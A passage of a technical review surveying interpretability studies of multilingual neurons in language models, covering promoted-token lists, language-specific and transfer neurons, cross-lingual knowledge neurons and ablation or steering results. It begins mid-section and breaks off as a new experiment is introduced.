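Most of the selected neurons have narrower lists. The table shows both ends of the lists for five of these neurons. The tokens are all Chinese or English, except for one German word.

| Neuron | Top of the list | Bottom of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 29, 6676 | yes, exactly, Yep | 都不 (neither), 不太 (not quite), neither |
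| Layer 30, 8233 | correctly, 正确 (correct), accurately | wrong, 不良 (bad), incorrect |
| Layer 27, 4971 | inefficient, 没能 (failed), disadvantage | successfully, 顺利 (smooth), 成功 (success) |
| Layer 27, 9766 | 是不可能 (impossible), neither, 不存在 (doesn't exist) | might, maybe, 有时候 (sometimes) |
| Layer 26, 744 | 未能 (failed), 不够 (not enough), nicht | 慎 (careful), 足 (sufficient), tend |

Lee and colleagues noticed that the directions for success tend to promote English words, while those for failure tend to promote Chinese ones. They suggest that this reflects the geometry of the model's internal space, but two simpler causes may contribute. First, the probe's failure vector has Chinese tokens for "unfinished", "unable" and "not" at the top of its list, so the directions closest to it are likely to favor Chinese as well. Second, Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for many Chinese phrases that begin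 with "not", such as 不够 ("not enough") and 不符合 ("does not conform"), which take several words in English. These phrases can fill the top of a negation neuron's list, and English spellings such as "yes", "Yes" and "Yep" can do the same for a success neuron.

### The bottom of the list

In four of the five rows, the lowest-scoring tokens mean roughly the opposite of the highest-scoring ones, often in both languages. The contrast is loose for neuron 744, which has "sufficient" against "not enough" but also includes "careful" and "tend". The lowest-scoring tokens can also span more languages than the highest-scoring ones. For neuron 6475 in layer 26, the highest-scoring tokens include "successful", while the lowest-scoring tokens mean "also" in English, Chinese, Russian, Portuguese and French.

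The lower ends matter because neurons often have negative coefficients. Lee and colleagues discovered this when they took 300 puzzles that the model had solved correctly and switched off the success neurons, setting the coefficients of 50 in each layer of the second half of the model to zero. The model still gave "this" a higher probability than "not", but the average probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to somewhere between 0.51 and 0.70 (parts of the paper disagree on the figure). Switching off the failure neurons as well made the model reject its own correct answers more often, which is odd if those neurons only promote words like "not".

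Their explanation is that Swish gives inactive neurons small negative coefficients. When the model has found a solution, the failure neurons are inactive, so each one subtracts a little of its output direction, which slightly supports success. This is plausible but incomplete, because Qwen's neurons are gated and the sign of the coefficient also depends on a second dot product. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of neurons had negative average coefficients in GPT-2 Medium, which has no gate. In the three gated models, the figure was almost exactly 50%, as expected if the second dot product is positive about as often as negative. An inactive failure neuron could therefore support either answer.

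The neurons also mattered less than some attention heads. Switching off three of the model's 576 heads made it reject correct solutions in nearly every case, and the coefficients of most success neurons dropped close to zero or below. The feed-forward neurons seem to strengthen a decision that earlier attention heads have already made possible. Lee and colleagues switched off random sets of heads as a control, but they ran no such control for neurons.

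The experiment shows that the selected neurons influence whether the model writes "this" or "not", but all of these puzzles and answers were in English. To test whether neuron 5650 promotes negation in several languages, researchers would need to raise its coefficient in German, Russian and Vietnamese texts and check whether each language's word for "not" becomes more likely.

### How common these directions are

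Neither study estimates what share of a model's neurons have multilingual lists. Both examined directions close to a probe for a meaningful property, and such directions are likely to have unusually meaningful lists. The single-concept neurons on which Avrahamy and colleagues tested kurtosis were unrepresentative in the same way.

However, selecting neurons by probe doesn't directly favor multilingual lists. Li and colleagues trained their probe on English comments and kept only neurons that fired on English prompts, which should have favored English word lists if anything. About ten of the 36 lists were still multilingual, which is a real finding about this group of neurons. The proportion looks lower in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Lee and colleagues print 14 lists for that model, and only the list for neuron 12793 has words from more than three languages.

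Multilingual token lists also appear outside feed-forward layers. Lasnier and colleagues decoded the vectors that carry meaning from the translation heads of Gemma 3 models. In every model with at least a billion parameters, the top tokens came from several languages and scripts, whichever two languages the model was translating between. In the 270-million-parameter model, the tokens were mostly noise. A link between translations may therefore require a minimum model size, at least in this family. Feed-forward output directions could be tested for the same threshold.

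The closest thing to a larger count comes from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), which distinguishes neurons associated with one language from those associated with several. In Llama 3.1 8B, 376 of the 403 neurons associated with Chinese were shared with at least one other language, compared with 198 of 978 for French and 84 of 999 for Indonesian. These figures can't replace a count of promoted tokens, because a neuron can be associated with two languages without promoting words that mean the same thing in both. Japanese has 371 shared neurons, almost as many as Chinese, so many of them may reflect characters that the two writing systems share.

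Researchers could feasibly count these neurons directly by reading the lists of a random sample and looking for words that share a meaning across languages. Avrahamy and colleagues drew 100 random neurons from each layer they studied, but this count would need a larger sample. If 1% of neurons had such lists, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time, while a sample of 1,000 would usually contain between four and 16. At the pace of Geva and colleagues' annotators, reading 1,000 lists would take about 140 hours, and an equally large control group of random vectors would double that time.

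## Directions that promote one language or language family

An output direction that promotes German words on any topic encodes only a choice of language. Many papers report "language-specific" neurons, but the term covers two properties. A neuron can fire mainly on German text, which depends on its key vectors, or it can promote mainly German words, which depends on its output direction. The two often coincide because German text usually continues in German, but a neuron can have one property without the other. Most of these studies measured only when neurons fire.

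### Token lists in a translation model

*Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model* (Ruiz Wilson, 2024), a master's thesis from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, projects all 4,096 output directions in the top feed-forward layer of the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 to list the tokens each neuron promotes. No later layer processes these neurons' output, so apart from normalization, the lists show their whole effect on the next word.

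To assign tokens to languages, Ruiz Wilson counted about 243 million tokens of text in 108 languages. At first nearly every neuron looked English, because 31% of the tokens were English and only 0.7% were Spanish. Treating all languages as equally common beforehand (a uniform prior) solved this:

P(ℓ | t) = P(t | ℓ) / sum of P(t | ℓ′) over all languages ℓ′

A token's probability for a language is its frequency in that language divided by the sum of its frequencies in all the languages. If "não" makes up 1% of the tokens in Portuguese, 0.01% in one other language and none elsewhere, it counts as 99% Portuguese. A neuron's score for a language is the sum of its top tokens' probabilities for that language. A neuron has low language entropy if its top tokens belong mostly to a few languages. Ruiz Wilson repeated the calculation for the tokens at the bottom of each neuron's list.

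The thesis also uses TF-IDF, a measure from search engines. It multiplies a token's frequency in a language by log(108 / number of languages that contain the token). A comma that occurs in all 108 languages therefore gets a weight of zero, while a token found in only two gets a large weight.

The neuron with the lowest entropy favors Bantu languages, a family spoken across central, eastern and southern Africa. However, French scores slightly above Lingala, a Bantu language, on TF-IDF. Neuron 2949 has its clearest pattern at the bottom of its token list. The probabilities suggest English and Bosnian, an unlikely pair, but TF-IDF gives Serbian and Bosnian, followed by Macedonian. Because NLLB-200 uses ReLU, this neuron makes those languages' tokens less likely whenever it fires.

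Neuron 2088 combines both written standards of Norwegian with Slovenian, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian in the Latin alphabet. These languages don't form a family, so the direction may be a sum of two parts.

Ruiz Wilson suggests that the model groups related languages, even though its training data labels them separately. Shared tokens could produce much of this pattern. Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian share most of their vocabulary, so a direction that promoted only Croatian words would score highly for all three.

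Neuron 2865 suppresses punctuation. Of the 19 tokens that the thesis prints for it, 18 are punctuation marks, with scores from −11.6 for a hyphen to −7.4 for an apostrophe, and the other is the letter "e". The neuron's entropy of 4.52 is so high that its tokens seem to come from every language equally, but since they are nearly all punctuation, this is not evidence of a shared meaning.

The entropy of 4.52 was probably calculated with natural logarithms, although the thesis defines entropy in bits. Ruiz Wilson calls the distribution very uniform, but 4.52 bits would correspond to an even spread over only 23 of the 108 languages, and the maximum would be 6.75. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 4.68, and 4.52 corresponds to an even spread over about 92 languages.

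These are a few selected neurons from one layer. The thesis doesn't estimate how many of the 4,096 resemble them, compare them with random vectors, or test whether changing their coefficients changes the translations. NLLB-200 receives a tag naming the target language, and its top layer is the last layer that can make that language's words more likely. Directions that promote one language may therefore be more common there than in the middle of a general language model.

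### Neurons that fire on one language

In 2024, Tang and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues separately identified language-specific neurons from their firing. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, describe the method of Tang's group, language activation probability entropy:

1. Run the model on text in each language and record the share of tokens on which each neuron's activation is above zero.
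2. Divide each neuron's shares by their total, so that they add up to one, and compute their entropy.
3. Discard neurons that seldom fire in any language. In Llama 2 70B, a neuron had to fire on about half the tokens of at least one language.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of German tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of four other languages. Its entropy is 0.91 nats, compared with a maximum of 1.61 for five languages. The third step matters because a neuron that fired on one German token in a thousand, and on no tokens in the other languages, would have an entropy of zero.

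Kojima and colleagues instead measured how well a neuron's activation separates sentences in one language from sentences in the others. According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, they kept the 1,000 neurons most positively associated with the language and the 1,000 most negatively associated with it.

Both methods use the output of the activation function, which in a gated model is only one factor of the coefficient that scales a neuron's output direction. A neuron identified as "German" may therefore add almost nothing on German text, or even subtract its output direction.

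In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues applied the entropy method to 21 languages in four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy included 1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but only 269 for French and 61 for English. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, more than two-thirds of each language's total.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems need their own neurons. Tokenization could also explain part of the difference. A tokenizer that splits Tibetan into bytes produces the same few tokens repeatedly, so a neuron that detects one of them will fire on much of any Tibetan text, even if it has no connection with Tibetan words.

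### Changing the output language

Gurgurov and colleagues also tested how these neurons affect the output. They asked models six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each of the 21 languages. They set the activations of the input language's neurons to zero or slightly below, and increased the activation of each of the target language's neurons by its average on text in that language. An automatic classifier then identified the language of the reply.

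The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B replied in the target language when researchers changed the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Replacement sets the target neurons to fixed values, as the 2024 studies did. The third method adds the difference between the average activations for the target language and for the other 20 languages.

| Method | Target neurons only | Input language switched off too |
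|---|---|---|
| Adding the average activation | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replacing the activation | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Adding the difference in averages | 37.5% | 51.2% |

In one example, the model received the question "How are you today?" in German and replied in Japanese that it was well. A set of directions that changes the output language without changing the meaning would produce this result. However, the success rate measures only the language of the reply, so some replies counted as successes may not have answered the question. The model was relatively easy to force into Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, and harder to force into languages with less training text.

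This experiment tests the effect of the neurons' outputs, but it changes thousands of neurons at once. At the 5% setting, there are 1,965 German neurons and 2,286 Japanese neurons. Some could promote Japanese words directly, others could act through later layers, and many could have no effect.

When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the English neurons and asked 70 questions in English, some answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also switched off the French neurons, the replacement language was usually Russian. Some answers stayed in English throughout, so the selected neurons can't be the only source of the model's preference for English.

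It is less certain whether changing such neurons can improve a model's abilities. According to *Language Arithmetics*, Mondal and colleagues found in 2025 that replacing the neurons' activations or fine-tuning the neurons brought little benefit on reasoning and question-answering tasks. Gurgurov and colleagues report modest gains from adding activations, including up to 10% in translation scores, though some combinations of languages made results worse.

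### Transfer neurons

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, by Tezuka and Inoue, proposes that some of these feed-forward neurons move a model's internal state between regions. Under this hypothesis, the state moves from a region specific to the input language into a shared region, then back to a language-specific region before the model produces output.

The paper represents each region by its centroid, the average residual stream over 1,000 sentences. Let x′ be the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer and C the centroid of the target region in that layer. The score of neuron i is:

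Scoreᵢ = average over sentences of [cos(x′ + mᵢvᵢ, C) − cos(x′, C)]

A positive score means the neuron's own contribution turns the residual stream toward the target region. Tezuka and Inoue looked for Type-1 neurons in layers 1 to 20 and Type-2 neurons in layers 21 to 32. The target for Type-1 neurons is the shared region, estimated by averaging the representations of English sentences and their translations, and the target for Type-2 neurons is the language's own region. The study covers Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

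Unlike the firing methods, this score includes the output direction and the full coefficient with its sign, so a neuron can score highly for Japanese by subtracting a direction that points away from the Japanese region.

Tezuka and Inoue then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring Type-1 neurons for each language, about 0.2% of all neurons. Normally, a sentence and its translation produce much more similar middle-layer states than two unrelated sentences do. Switching off the Type-1 neurons sharply reduced this difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

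Question answering also got worse. The next table gives results for Llama 3 8B on questions where its original answer scored above 0.5 for word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Language | Original score | Change without Type-1 neurons | Change without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
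| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The random control shows that the selected neurons matter, but the order of the languages is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. Italian and Dutch lost by far the most accuracy, even though they start closest to the English region and so should need the least transfer. Their translations also stayed more similar to English after the ablation than the Japanese and Korean ones did. The Type-1 neurons may do something else that question answering in Italian and Dutch depends on.

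Type-2 neurons are more closely associated with particular languages than Type-1 neurons are. Tezuka and Inoue computed the correlation ratio, the share of the variation in a neuron's coefficient that depends on whether the input is in the target language. For the top 100 Type-2 neurons in Llama 3 8B, it averaged 0.40 for Japanese, 0.33 for Korean, 0.27 for Dutch and 0.19 for Italian. The Type-1 averages were 0.16 for Japanese and 0.05 or less for the other languages. Many neurons that earlier studies called language-specific may therefore be Type-2 neurons.

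Related languages also shared more of these neurons. Of the neurons in the top 1,000 for Dutch or Italian, 51% were in the top 1,000 for both, compared with 23% for Japanese and Dutch. Switching off the Type-2 neurons delayed the move toward each language's own region in the last layers.

These measurements don't show which words a transfer neuron promotes. The states come from the last token of each sentence, often a punctuation mark, so the Japanese centroid partly reflects what follows the end of a Japanese sentence. Kim and Lee's results also suggest that a neuron could move the residual stream into the Japanese region even if none of the words it promotes most are Japanese.

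### Language information at every depth

Studies of the whole residual stream find language information in more places than studies of selected neurons do. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) trained a classifier at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to identify about 200 languages from the average vector of a sentence. The classifiers scored 0.91 at the first layer and at least 0.88 at every other layer, where 1 is a perfect score.

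Martins and Dunn also compared 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament in their Portuguese, Spanish and French versions. In layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences were closer to the average for their own language than to the averages for the other two. They conclude that every layer contains language information, contrary to a common view of the middle layers. They don't rule out that the same layers also hold concepts shared between languages.

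A classifier can identify a text's language at every layer even if no neuron adds language information. For example, the embedding of "não" already marks a text as Portuguese, and the residual stream carries that signal to later layers.

Another of their experiments shows that the model adds language information too. They collected 70 sentences that read the same in Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one and averaged only the vectors of the ambiguous sentence. These vectors moved toward the language of the added sentence, with smaller shifts in the first and last layers. Since the ambiguous tokens hadn't changed, attention must have carried the language information over from the added sentence. The experiment doesn't separate this effect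 from any contribution by feed-forward neurons.

A direction can respond reliably to a language without helping the model write it. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) collected, for each language, the sparse-autoencoder directions in the residual stream, usually called features, that were active on every one of 100 sentences. Many of these features didn't raise the scores of the language's own tokens. One fired on 88% of all tokens, and another responded to headings and punctuation.

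To remove such features, they gave the model random strings of tokens and discarded every feature that these also activated reliably. In Llama 3.1 8B, usually fewer than five features per language remained. Wong and colleagues then ablated the top two in each layer by removing the part of the residual stream that lies along them:

x_new = x − (d · x)d, where d has length 1

This made the model worse at predicting text in the target language but barely affected its predictions in other languages. Adding the features could also switch the language the model wrote in. When Wong and colleagues skipped the filter, the share of outputs in the target language fell by a factor of about 18.

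English was the exception, since ablating its few remaining features had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts. Their filter may also contribute to the result. Much of Llama's vocabulary consists of English words and fragments, which therefore appear often in random strings. A feature that detects English could fire on nearly every such string, and the filter would then discard it. But the filter can't explain why the entropy method also found so few English neurons, so the exception is probably real.

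### When a feature fires on one language and promotes another

Andrylie and colleagues provide the best comparison between what activates a feature and which tokens it promotes, because they selected features by their activation and then listed the tokens those features promoted. They used sparse autoencoders trained on the feed-forward outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, with 131,072 features in each of its 16 layers. A feature's direction is a recurring part of the whole layer's output, not the output direction of a single neuron.

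They adapted the entropy method to these features. A feature counted as language-specific if it fired on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its text samples, and if its firing rate in every other language was less than half as high. Of about two million features, 540 met these conditions across 15 languages, mostly in the middle and late layers. This is consistent with Martins and Dunn's results for the same model, since information can be present in every layer but have dedicated features in only some.

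As a group, the features affect what the model writes. Subtracting a language's features made the model worse mainly at predicting that language. When the model wrote without a prompt, adding them could make it switch languages partway through a text. In one case, the model began a programming exercise in English and continued in Spanish. Larger additions produced the target language more often but also more incoherent text.

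The individual token lists are much less uniform than this suggests. The table shows excerpts from six, with translations where the meaning matters.

| Fires mainly on | Layer and feature | Promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| French | 5, 63694 | France, Antoine, 프랑스 (Korean for "France"), Quebec, 法国 (Chinese for "France") |
| French | 12, 22084 | quelque, trois, même, sous, pour |
| German | 14, 312 | und ("and"), och (Swedish "and"), og (Danish and Norwegian "and"), oder ("or") |
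| German | 15, 17109 | Pokemon, Taco, Spider, Elvis, Tesla |
| Chinese | 14, 12944 | 第一次 ("first time"), 首 ("first"), पहल (the start of Hindi "first"), ersten (German "first") |
| Chinese | 15, 38094 | 提交 ("submit"), 注册 ("register"), 访问 ("visit"), 登录 ("log in") |

Feature 22084 is language-specific in the expected sense, since it promotes common French words with unrelated meanings. Feature 38094 promotes only Chinese words, but all of them are typical of websites, so the direction combines a language with a topic. Feature 17109 activates on German but promotes brands and characters that are hardly German.

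By a rough count, seven of the 11 French lists consist mostly of French words or word parts. Only eight of the 24 Chinese lists are at least half Chinese tokens, and seven of those eight are in the last two layers. This comparison somewhat understates the share of Chinese, because Llama's vocabulary lacks single tokens for some characters, which appear in the lists as unreadable fragments. Even so, several lists for features that fire on Chinese are full of English word parts.

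The features for "and" and "first" are exceptions because they promote words that share a meaning across languages, even though the method selected them for firing on one language. The Chinese feature promotes words in three scripts, and the words don't resemble one another. A classification based on firing would count both features as evidence that the model represents languages separately, but their directions look more like the ones that promote "não", "nicht" and 不 in Qwen.

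## Whether the same neurons serve one meaning in every input language

A neuron's output weights are fixed, so if a neuron fires for negation in both French and English text, it adds the same vector in both cases. Something else must then determine whether the model writes "pas" or "not." The vector could still contain information besides the meaning.

### The fixed-vector argument

In the four-word vocabulary, a neuron with coefficient m and output direction v changes the logarithm of the odds between "not" and "não" by m times v · (e_not − e_não). Let m_E be its coefficient on English text about negation and m_P its coefficient on Portuguese text about negation. The neuron's direct contribution to the difference between the two texts is:

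(m_E − m_P) × v · (e_not − e_não)

This is zero if the coefficients are equal or if the direction favors neither word. So if the coefficients are equal, the argument holds even for a direction that favors the English word.

Suppose the residual stream is at (0, −1, 0) in a Portuguese text, and a negation neuron with the English-leaning direction (1, 1, 0) fires with a coefficient of 1. "Not" and "não" are then tied at 44% each. If a later neuron that fires only on Portuguese text adds (0, −1, 0), "não" rises to 77.6% and "not" falls to 10.5%. In an English text where the residual stream starts at (0, 1, 0), the negation neuron adds the same vector and "not" reaches 86.5%. The right word is the most likely in both texts, even though the shared vector always pushes toward English.

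A neuron's coefficient may also differ between languages. If it is 2 on English text and 0.5 on Portuguese text, and the neuron raises the log odds of "not" over "não" by 4 on the English text and by 1 on the Portuguese, then the neuron helps to choose the language. A difference in sign matters even more. A gated neuron with the direction (0, 1, 0) could have a coefficient of 1 on English negations and −1 on Portuguese ones. It would respond to one meaning in both languages, but its output would encode only a choice of language.

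As with language-specific neurons, firing shows only what a neuron responds to. For example, a neuron that detects negation in every language might promote the verbs that tend to come next instead of words for "not".

Some evidence suggests that languages share coefficients. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found that translations had more similar middle-layer states and patterns of neuron activity than unrelated sentences did. But the neuron comparison covers thousands of neurons at once, so it doesn't show which ones respond to a particular meaning.

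### Knowledge neurons in English and Chinese

Facts make a good test because the answer to a factual question is often a different word in each language. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023) looked for neurons that help a model state a fact in both English and Chinese. The models studied were mGPT and mBERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words.

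They gave the model a prompt such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___" and scored each neuron by its effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

score = (m − m′) × ∫₀¹ P′(m′ + α(m − m′)) dα

Here m is the neuron's actual value, m′ is a baseline value from a prompt with one word blanked out, and P′ is the rate at which P changes with the neuron's value. When only this neuron changes, the integral equals the change in P between the baseline and the actual value, so if P rises from 22% to 30%, the score is 0.08. Chen and colleagues approximated the integral in steps, added up the scores over the words of the prompt and rescaled them within each layer.

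A neuron counted as a language-independent knowledge neuron if its score in both languages exceeded a set fraction of the highest score for that language. This method measures a neuron's effect on the answer as well as its activity, so it is more relevant to output directions than counting how often the neuron fires.

Most of the shared neurons were in the last one or two layers. No layer comes after mGPT's final layer to translate a neuron's output, so a neuron there that makes both the English and the Chinese answer more likely must either raise the scores of both words directly or lower the scores of competing words. A list of the tokens these neurons promote would have distinguished these two possibilities, but Chen and colleagues didn't provide one.

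The researchers suppressed the neurons in one test and strengthened them in another. For each test, they divided the average change in the probability of the related fact by the change for an unrelated fact, then added the two ratios. Neurons with no special connection to the fact should therefore score about 2. The shared neurons scored 7.2 in mBERT and 8.9 in mGPT on Chinese facts, but only 2.4 and 2.5 on English facts. Editing each language's own neurons in turn scored higher for English (3.8 and 4.3) but lower for Chinese (4.1 and 3.7). The evidence for shared storage is thus much stronger for Chinese facts.

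Suppressing one neuron at a time can also miss stored facts. Chen and colleagues found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one alone hardly affected the answer, but suppressing both made it much less likely. Such pairs also appeared in single-language models, so they aren't simply one copy of a fact for each language.

### Seven languages and the MATRICE method

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, extended the search to English, French, Chinese, Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean. Their dataset has 7,849 facts, each worded in several ways, for a total of more than 170,000 prompts. Their method, MATRICE, favors neurons whose scores are high and stable across wordings and languages. It subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from a neuron's average score, first over the wordings and then over the languages. Unlike taking the intersection of the neurons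 found in each language, this doesn't automatically reject a neuron that narrowly misses the threshold in one language.

As printed, the formula for combining languages rescales each neuron's scores so that the language with the lowest score gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 then count the same as 1, 2 and 3, and a neuron that matters equally in every language has no defined score. These problems may come from a misprint, since the selected neurons did have a larger effect than random ones.

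In one experiment, Cao and colleagues erased facts by setting the selected neurons' feed-forward weights to zero. The table shows how often this worked, averaged over the seven languages, and how often the model's answer to an unrelated prompt stayed the same.

| Model | Success, random neurons | Success, intersection method | Success, MATRICE | Unrelated answers unchanged, MATRICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
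| mBERT | 29.1% | 35.9% | 48.7% | 7.2% |
| mGPT | 34.2% | 42.0% | 57.1% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.5% | 47.4% | 64.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 50.3% | 68.2% | 10.1% |

The last column makes the others hard to interpret. An edit that changes about 90% of unrelated answers has damaged the model broadly, so we would expect it to erase many of the targeted facts too. Cao and colleagues attribute the damage to low thresholds, which selected a relatively large number of neurons. MATRICE's advantage over random neurons is still evidence that the selected neurons matter in many languages, but not that each set stores one fact.

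Another of their experiments changed the weights to replace one answer with another, by subtracting the vector for the old answer's English word and adding the vector for the new one's. Llama 3 8B then gave the new answer for 82% of the facts in English and for 62–82% in the other six languages. Although this looks like the case in which a shared vector favors English and later layers correct it, the edit may have made the new answer more likely whatever the question was. Editing random neurons succeeded for 33–61% of the facts, and the MATRICE edit left only 12% of unrelated answers intact.

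Cao and colleagues also doubled the activity of the selected neurons on questions that the models had answered wrongly in Finnish, Hungarian, Japanese and Korean, which corrected some of the answers. For example, when asked what Istanbul Airport is named after, Llama 3 8B originally answered correctly in English but not in those four languages. With the neurons strengthened, it answered "Istanbul" in all of them. However, MATRICE uses the correct answer to choose the neurons, so strengthening them should raise that answer's probability even if the model doesn't store the fact there.

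### How thresholds and intersections shape the counts

Neither study reports how many shared neurons it found. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) do in *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons*, but their counts depend almost entirely on the threshold used to select neurons. For each fact, they had a language model write 30 paraphrases of a question and counted how often each neuron fired on them in each language. They kept a neuron if its count exceeded a fraction β of the highest count in its layer, and then identified the neurons kept for both English and Chinese.

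The table shows the average share of a layer's neurons that passed, in the layers that Zhang and colleagues edited.

| Model | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 67.9% | 13.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 96.0% | 47.0% | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 92.9% | 49.9% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

At β = 0, a neuron counts as shared if it fires at least once in each language, and nearly every neuron does. The conclusion that a fact activates a shared set of neurons in both languages is therefore true but uninformative. For Llama and Qwen, the count also ignores the sign of the coefficient, so a neuron that adds its output direction in English and subtracts it in Chinese would still count as shared.

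To map where shared neurons are, Zhang and colleagues used stricter thresholds and about 100,000 English sentences covering 34 kinds of facts, with Chinese translations. Shared neurons were most common in the middle layers and the last layer, with middle-layer peaks at layer 12 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. But a neuron that fires on nearly any text would also count as shared, and the researchers did not compare these results with results from sentences that state no facts.

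Their editing results don't show that the choice of neurons matters much either. For each fact, they trained a small adjustment to the selected neurons' values and applied it only when a question mentioned that fact's subject. In BLOOMZ, where they selected about a quarter of the neurons in four layers, the average score across all editing tests was 77.9. Adjusting an equal number of random neurons from the same layers gave 77.7. Apparently, almost any set of neurons can produce the new answer when thousands of values can be adjusted.

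The count of shared neurons also depends on how many languages are compared. Suppose a truly shared neuron passes the threshold 80% of the time in each language, independently of the others. It will appear in both lists 64% of the time when two languages are compared, but in all seven lists only 21% of the time when seven are. Chance matches drop even faster. If each list contains a random 10% of the neurons, two lists share about 1% of all neurons and seven share almost none. A long two-language intersection may therefore consist largely of coincidences, while a short seven-language one may omit most of the neurons that the languages share.

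### Facts with separate neurons

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found that mBERT represents some facts differently in different languages. They looked only at facts that the model predicted correctly, in the 30 languages where it did best. For each fact, they identified the 50 neurons whose values differed most from their average on other facts of the same kind. A neuron that fires on any question about capitals would therefore not be among the 50 for Tanzania's capital.

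A prompt about where William Pitt the Younger worked produced similar patterns of activity in English and German. The patterns for Indonesian and Malay were also similar to each other, but differed from those for English and German. Zhao and colleagues call separate representations like these "language-independent" because each language has its own neurons. Chen and colleagues use the term for neurons that languages share, so it describes opposite findings in the two papers' titles.

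To measure the overlap, Zhao and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average over all pairs of languages was 0.24, which means that two lists of 50 typically shared about 19 neurons. For English and Chinese it was 0.21, or about 17 neurons. Two random lists from a model of this size would rarely share even one neuron, so the overlap is much larger than chance would produce, although most neurons on each list are not on the other.

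Shared words may explain some of the overlap. English and Chinese had similar patterns for certain facts about products developed by Google, where "Google" appears in both languages. The study didn't switch any neurons off, so it doesn't show that mBERT needs separate neurons to recall the same fact in each language.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether facts had passed from one language to another during training. They searched each language's Wikipedia, which mBERT had learned from, for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Some correct answers had no such passage, but many of these were easy to guess, such as the owner of Sega Sports R&D. A smaller number were hard to guess, including some in Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. The hard-to-guess answers are the study's best evidence of transfer, though a simple text search can miss a fact that a page words differently.

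### How concept neurons align during training

Models may also start with separate neurons for each language and come to share them during training. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, propose that models first learn "house", "casa" and "Haus" separately, then merge them because their capacity is limited. They tested this on saved copies of BLOOM from different points in training, mainly the 560-million-parameter version. They repeated the main measurements on a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and on a small model they trained on 16 languages.

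They scored individual neurons on 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each sense they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't, and machine-translated all of them into the other languages. They took each neuron's highest value in each sentence, sorted the sentences by that value from highest to lowest, and computed the average precision. For example, if two of four sentences are about earthquakes and a neuron ranks them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83. A neuron that ranked every earthquake sentence above all the others would score 1.

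This gives every neuron a score for each concept in each language. Riemenschneider and Frank then measured how strongly the scores for one language correlated with those for another. The correlation was fairly weak after 1,000 training steps and much stronger after 100,000, then changed little until step 400,000. Scores were often more similar between related languages and between languages with the same script. The scores for Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu were also very similar even though these languages use different scripts, so shared tokens can't explain all of the alignment.

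By the end of training, two languages shared on average about 83 of their 500 best neurons for a concept, or a sixth. Two random sets of 500 would share only two or three, because BLOOM-560M has about 98,000 feed-forward neurons. The unshared neurons aren't necessarily specific to one language, since a neuron that ranks 490th in Spanish and 510th in Hindi counts as unshared.

The overlap between languages was greatest in layers 10 to 17 of 24, where it developed later in training. Early layers also contained many neurons that predicted a concept well, probably because they detected particular words, but languages shared few of them. This helps to rule out the explanation that the shared neurons only detect particular words. Some of the overlap could still come from the translated sentences, which keep the same numbers and many of the same names. For example, a neuron that detects earthquake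 magnitudes would look like a shared neuron for the concept of an earthquake.

The middle layers also became less language-specific. After 1,000 training steps, a classifier could reliably identify the language from a single token's vector at any layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy was 57% at the first layer, rose until layer 5, fell until layer 14 and then rose again. Martins and Dunn found strong language information at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but they averaged over whole sentences, which makes a weak signal easier to detect.

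*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports a similar trend between models, with newer generations that have better multilingual abilities tending to depend more on neurons that languages share. Because those models also differ in their training data, the study of BLOOM is better evidence about what training itself changes.

### Neurons found from Spanish text, output in English

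Riemenschneider and Frank then tested whether these neurons affect what BLOOM-560M writes. They proceeded as follows:

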